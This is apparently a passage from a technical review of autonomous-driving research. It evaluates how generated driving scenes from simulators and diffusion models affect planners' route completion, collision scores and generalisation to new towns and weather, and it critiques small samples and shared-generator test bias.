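MPA performed nearly as well in the new city. Its gains are almost entirely in route completion. In the ten dangerous scenes, the collision score rose by 2.8 points for VAD and fell by 8.9 points for LTF.

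The collision score is a poor guide here, however. HUGSIM's vehicle boxes do not match the vehicles' real sizes, which causes some false alarms. The score also covers only the time before the run ends. A very simple planner in the same test scored 93.5 in the dangerous scenes because it completed just 4.9% of the route. A real collision ends the run, so a car that completes 96.6% of its routes on average can't be colliding often. But a run also ends when the car leaves the road or drifts too far from its route, and MPA may be preventing those failures more than collisions.

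The ablations with UniAD support this reading for ordinary scenes. In Boston, the complete value model gave an overall driving score of 60.9 without the diffusion model. Removing the collision part lowered the score to 60.8, while removing the route part lowered it to 5.1. Adding the diffusion model to the complete value model left the score at 60.9, but raised route completion by about 20% in the ten dangerous scenes.

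Lin and colleagues also trained ordinary imitation policies on the safe parts of the same simulated drives. In Boston these scored 34.6 overall, below the 41.9 of an unmodified LTF trained without generated data, so the generated drives were not enough by themselves. The comparison favours MPA, though, because MPA builds on a finished planner, while the imitation policies start from a general image network.

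With only ten scenes, two policies that each succeed in 80% of cases would typically differ by 18 percentage points through chance alone. The gains in route completion are far larger than that, but the changes in the collision score are not. The training drives and all three tests also come from the same simulator, in which other vehicles replay their recordings, so the new city has new streets but not new kinds of images or traffic behaviour.

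### When one method makes both the training and the test scenes

Tian and colleagues' results give a rough measure of how much it can help to use the same generator for training and testing. Their benchmark, navhard, combines 244 difficult real scenes with 4,164 follow-up scenes rendered with Gaussian splatting, which SimScale's training scenes also use.

To make a training scene, Tian and colleagues push the ego vehicle off its recorded path, by up to 20 m along the road and 2 m sideways, while the surrounding traffic reacts through the Intelligent Driver Model. A rule-based planner with perfect knowledge of the scene then plans a good continuation from the new position. In a second version, the continuation is a human path that leads back to the recorded route. They made 237,000 scenes of the first type and 147,000 of the second from 100,000 real scenes, and trained each planner on real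 and generated scenes together.

| Planner | Gain on real difficult scenes | Gain on rendered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| LTF | 5.0 points | 5.6 points |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| GTRS-Dense, smaller image network | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| GTRS-Dense, larger image network | 2.1 | 6.9 |

The average gain is 6.6 points on rendered scenes and 3.3 on real ones. Some of the difference may come from the planners' familiarity with rendered images. Some may reflect better driving, because the rendered scenes start away from the human's path and SimScale trains planners to drive from such positions. The data cannot separate these two effects. On navtest, a set of 12,146 mostly ordinary real scenes, the four planners gained between 0.6 and 2.9 points.

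GTRS-Dense scores a fixed list of 16,384 paths, so it can learn from the simulator's score for each path without an example to copy. The larger version scored 48.0 on navhard when the generated scenes supplied only rewards, and 47.7 when they also supplied an example path. In training on real scenes only, removing the human example lowered the score from 41.9 to 38.8. The model seems to need some imitation signal, which the real recordings can provide.

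This is probably the driving result closest to offline reinforcement learning on generated scenes, since the planner learns the outcomes of many actions from a fixed dataset. Unlike in Q-learning, each score covers a few seconds and no value function accounts for what happens afterwards. Reactive traffic also helped, as the planner scored 46.7 with 120,000 reactive scenes, compared with 45.6 with 141,000 scenes in which the traffic did not react.

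SafeFusion has the shared-generator problem more severely, because the same generator made its training scenes and all its collision tests. A language model turns a written description of a crash into a list of vehicles, and a transformer places them on a map and moves them. Of 53,510 attempts, 2,268 produced a crash between vehicles that kept to their lanes. Wang, Lan and colleagues kept the 1,902 in which at least one path from a fixed list avoids the crash, and used 1,702 for training and 200 for testing. As with GTRS-Dense, the planner learns to predict the simulator's score for every path on the list.

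The reported 56% improvement is the rise in the overall score from 0.266, for a version of the planner that also learns by imitation, to 0.415. Without imitation or the collision scenes, the planner scored 0.336, so the collision scenes account for a gain of about 24%. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 0.530 to 0.625, which is about 19 more of the 200 scenes, or roughly two standard errors. More than a third of the scenes apparently still ended in an at-fault crash, although all of these crashes were avoidable.

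On ordinary real recordings, SafeFusion scored 0.832 and the planner trained without collision scenes scored 0.833, so training on collision scenes did no harm. Wang, Lan and colleagues also tested on difficult real scenes, where the score rose from 0.264 to 0.400. But they picked those scenes because the original planner did badly in them, which would make almost any other planner look better. If two equally good planners each fail in a random 20% of scenes, the second will succeed in about 80% of the scenes where the first failed. A fair test would choose difficult scenes by some property of the traffic.

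### New weather, light and towns

Weather and lighting are the easiest new conditions to generate, because a video model can redraw the same traffic in rain or at midnight. Wang, Yang and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, built a diffusion model that does this using the map, bounding boxes, the ego vehicle's position, the weather and the sun's angle. They calculate the sun's angle from the time, date and place.

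They checked whether a planner responds to the generated video as it does to the real one. For each scene, the planner produces ten paths from the real video and ten from the generated version. They measured how far apart the two sets are by finding, for every path, the nearest one in the other set:

$$T = \frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i}\min_j\|\tau_i-\tau_j\| + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j}\min_i\|\tau_i-\tau_j\|$$

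Here $M$ and $N$ are both 10, $\tau_i$ is a path from the real video and $\tau_j$ is one from the generated video. They then shuffled the 20 paths between the two sets 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a larger $T$ than the true split, the planner is responding differently to the two videos and the scene fails the test. Perfect video would pass in about 95% of scenes, and their generated video passed in 69.6%. Without the boxes for other road users, the pass rate fell to 55.3%.

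The video model can change the weather or time of day while keeping the traffic the same, which isn't possible with real recordings because roads are also emptier at night. The planner's average path error over five seconds was 1.8% higher in rain than in dry weather and 1.2% higher at midnight than at noon. But the error was 14% higher on generated video than on real video of the same scenes, so the video model's inaccuracy has an effect many times larger than those of weather and light.

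For the training test, they fine-tuned one copy of the planner for 40,000 steps on real video. Another copy spent 20,000 steps on a million generated videos and then 20,000 on real ones. These are the average path errors on real recordings:

| Test recordings | Before fine-tuning | Real video only | Generated, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.755 | 0.747 | 0.733 |
| Rain | 0.854 | 0.848 | 0.838 |
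| Night | 0.737 | 0.733 | 0.710 |

Fine-tuning with generated videos lowered the error by 1.8% overall, 1.2% in rain and 3.1% at night compared with fine-tuning on real video only. The generated videos copied the weather and time of day of the real recordings, so they did not add rainy or night-time examples. The planner may just have benefited from more varied images of the same traffic.

The base training data contained some rain and night driving, so this test covers rare conditions more than unseen ones. The test is also open-loop, and DiffusionDrive's results show that open-loop gains can coincide with more crashes.

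The policy of Nagar and Das meets a new town and new weather together, in closed loop. It is a limiting case, since its diffusion model generates no roads, vehicles or images. The policy's encoder compresses the camera image, the planned route and the car's own measurements into a list of numbers $o$. The diffusion model adds noise to this list and removes the noise it predicts, which leaves a slightly altered version $o'$. An extra training term asks the policy to act almost the same way on both:

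$$L = L_{\text{SAC}} + \lambda\,\text{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid o')\right)$$

$L_{\text{SAC}}$ is the loss of soft actor-critic, a standard online algorithm. The policy trained for a million steps in one CARLA town under four kinds of weather. The table gives the share of routes in dense traffic that it completed without a collision.

| Test | Nagar and Das | Best earlier method |
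|---|---|---|
| Training town, training weather | 95.5% | 94.5% |
| New town, training weather | 90.0% | 82.3% |
| Training town, new weather | 92.2% | 85.4% |
| New town, new weather | 82.1% | 68.6% |

The lead over earlier methods grows from 1 to 13.5 points as the conditions become less familiar. The 95.0% average is less useful because it includes the training conditions and empty roads. The new town is a smaller version of the training town with different textures, so it is a mild test of new surroundings.

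The evidence that diffusion caused the improvement is weaker. In moderate traffic under test conditions, the same method succeeded in 86% of drives without the extra term and 92% with it, a gain of about five drives out of 80 (four runs of 20). Nagar and Das also compared settings of $\lambda$ under the test conditions, which biases the best setting's result upward. They did not compare the diffusion model with plain random noise, and they report that the altered numbers converge to the originals during training. The success rate also does not penalise running red lights, which the car sometimes did when the road was clear.

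### How much generated data to mix in

The best share of generated data in driving tests depends on what the scenes contain. SimScale's scenes put the car in unusual positions but are mostly not emergencies. Tian and colleagues kept the real data fixed, added generated scenes in stages and fitted a curve to the navhard score $S$:

$$S(N) = a\log^2 N + b\log N + c$$

$N$ is the total number of scenes. If $a$ is near zero, every doubling of the data adds about the same number of points. If $a$ is negative, the score eventually peaks and falls. With continuations from the rule-based planner, LTF stopped improving at about one generated scene per real scene and then got worse, while DiffusionDrive kept improving throughout.

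Tian and colleagues attribute this to the many generated scenes that start from the same real one but have different good continuations. LTF predicts a single path and tends to average these continuations, which a diffusion planner avoids. Continuations that led back to the human path stopped helping earlier for all planners, probably because they add less variety.

Collision scenes call for a much smaller share. Wang, Lan and colleagues drew each training batch either from real recordings or from collision scenes, at different ratios:

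| Real batches per collision batch | Score on collision scenes | Score on ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|
| No collision scenes | 0.266 | 0.831 |
| 5 | 0.411 | 0.802 |
| 10 | 0.415 | 0.832 |
| 15 | 0.404 | 0.835 |
| Both datasets merged | 0.346 | 0.830 |

With five ordinary batches for every batch of collision scenes, the planner drove worse in ordinary traffic and no better in dangerous traffic. A ratio of ten to one worked best, but the researchers chose it using the test scenes. At that ratio, about 9% of the batches were collision scenes, close to the 13.6% of training samples that Seyam and colleagues took from their 50 targeted scenes.

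In at least one comparison, the content of the scenes mattered more than their number. Seyam and colleagues found that 50 scenes of recovery data, based on SimScale's idea, lowered collisions by only 3 to 4 points, while 50 targeted attacks lowered them by 16 to 18. This is not evidence against SimScale itself, which used more than 100,000 scenes. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of data at that scale.
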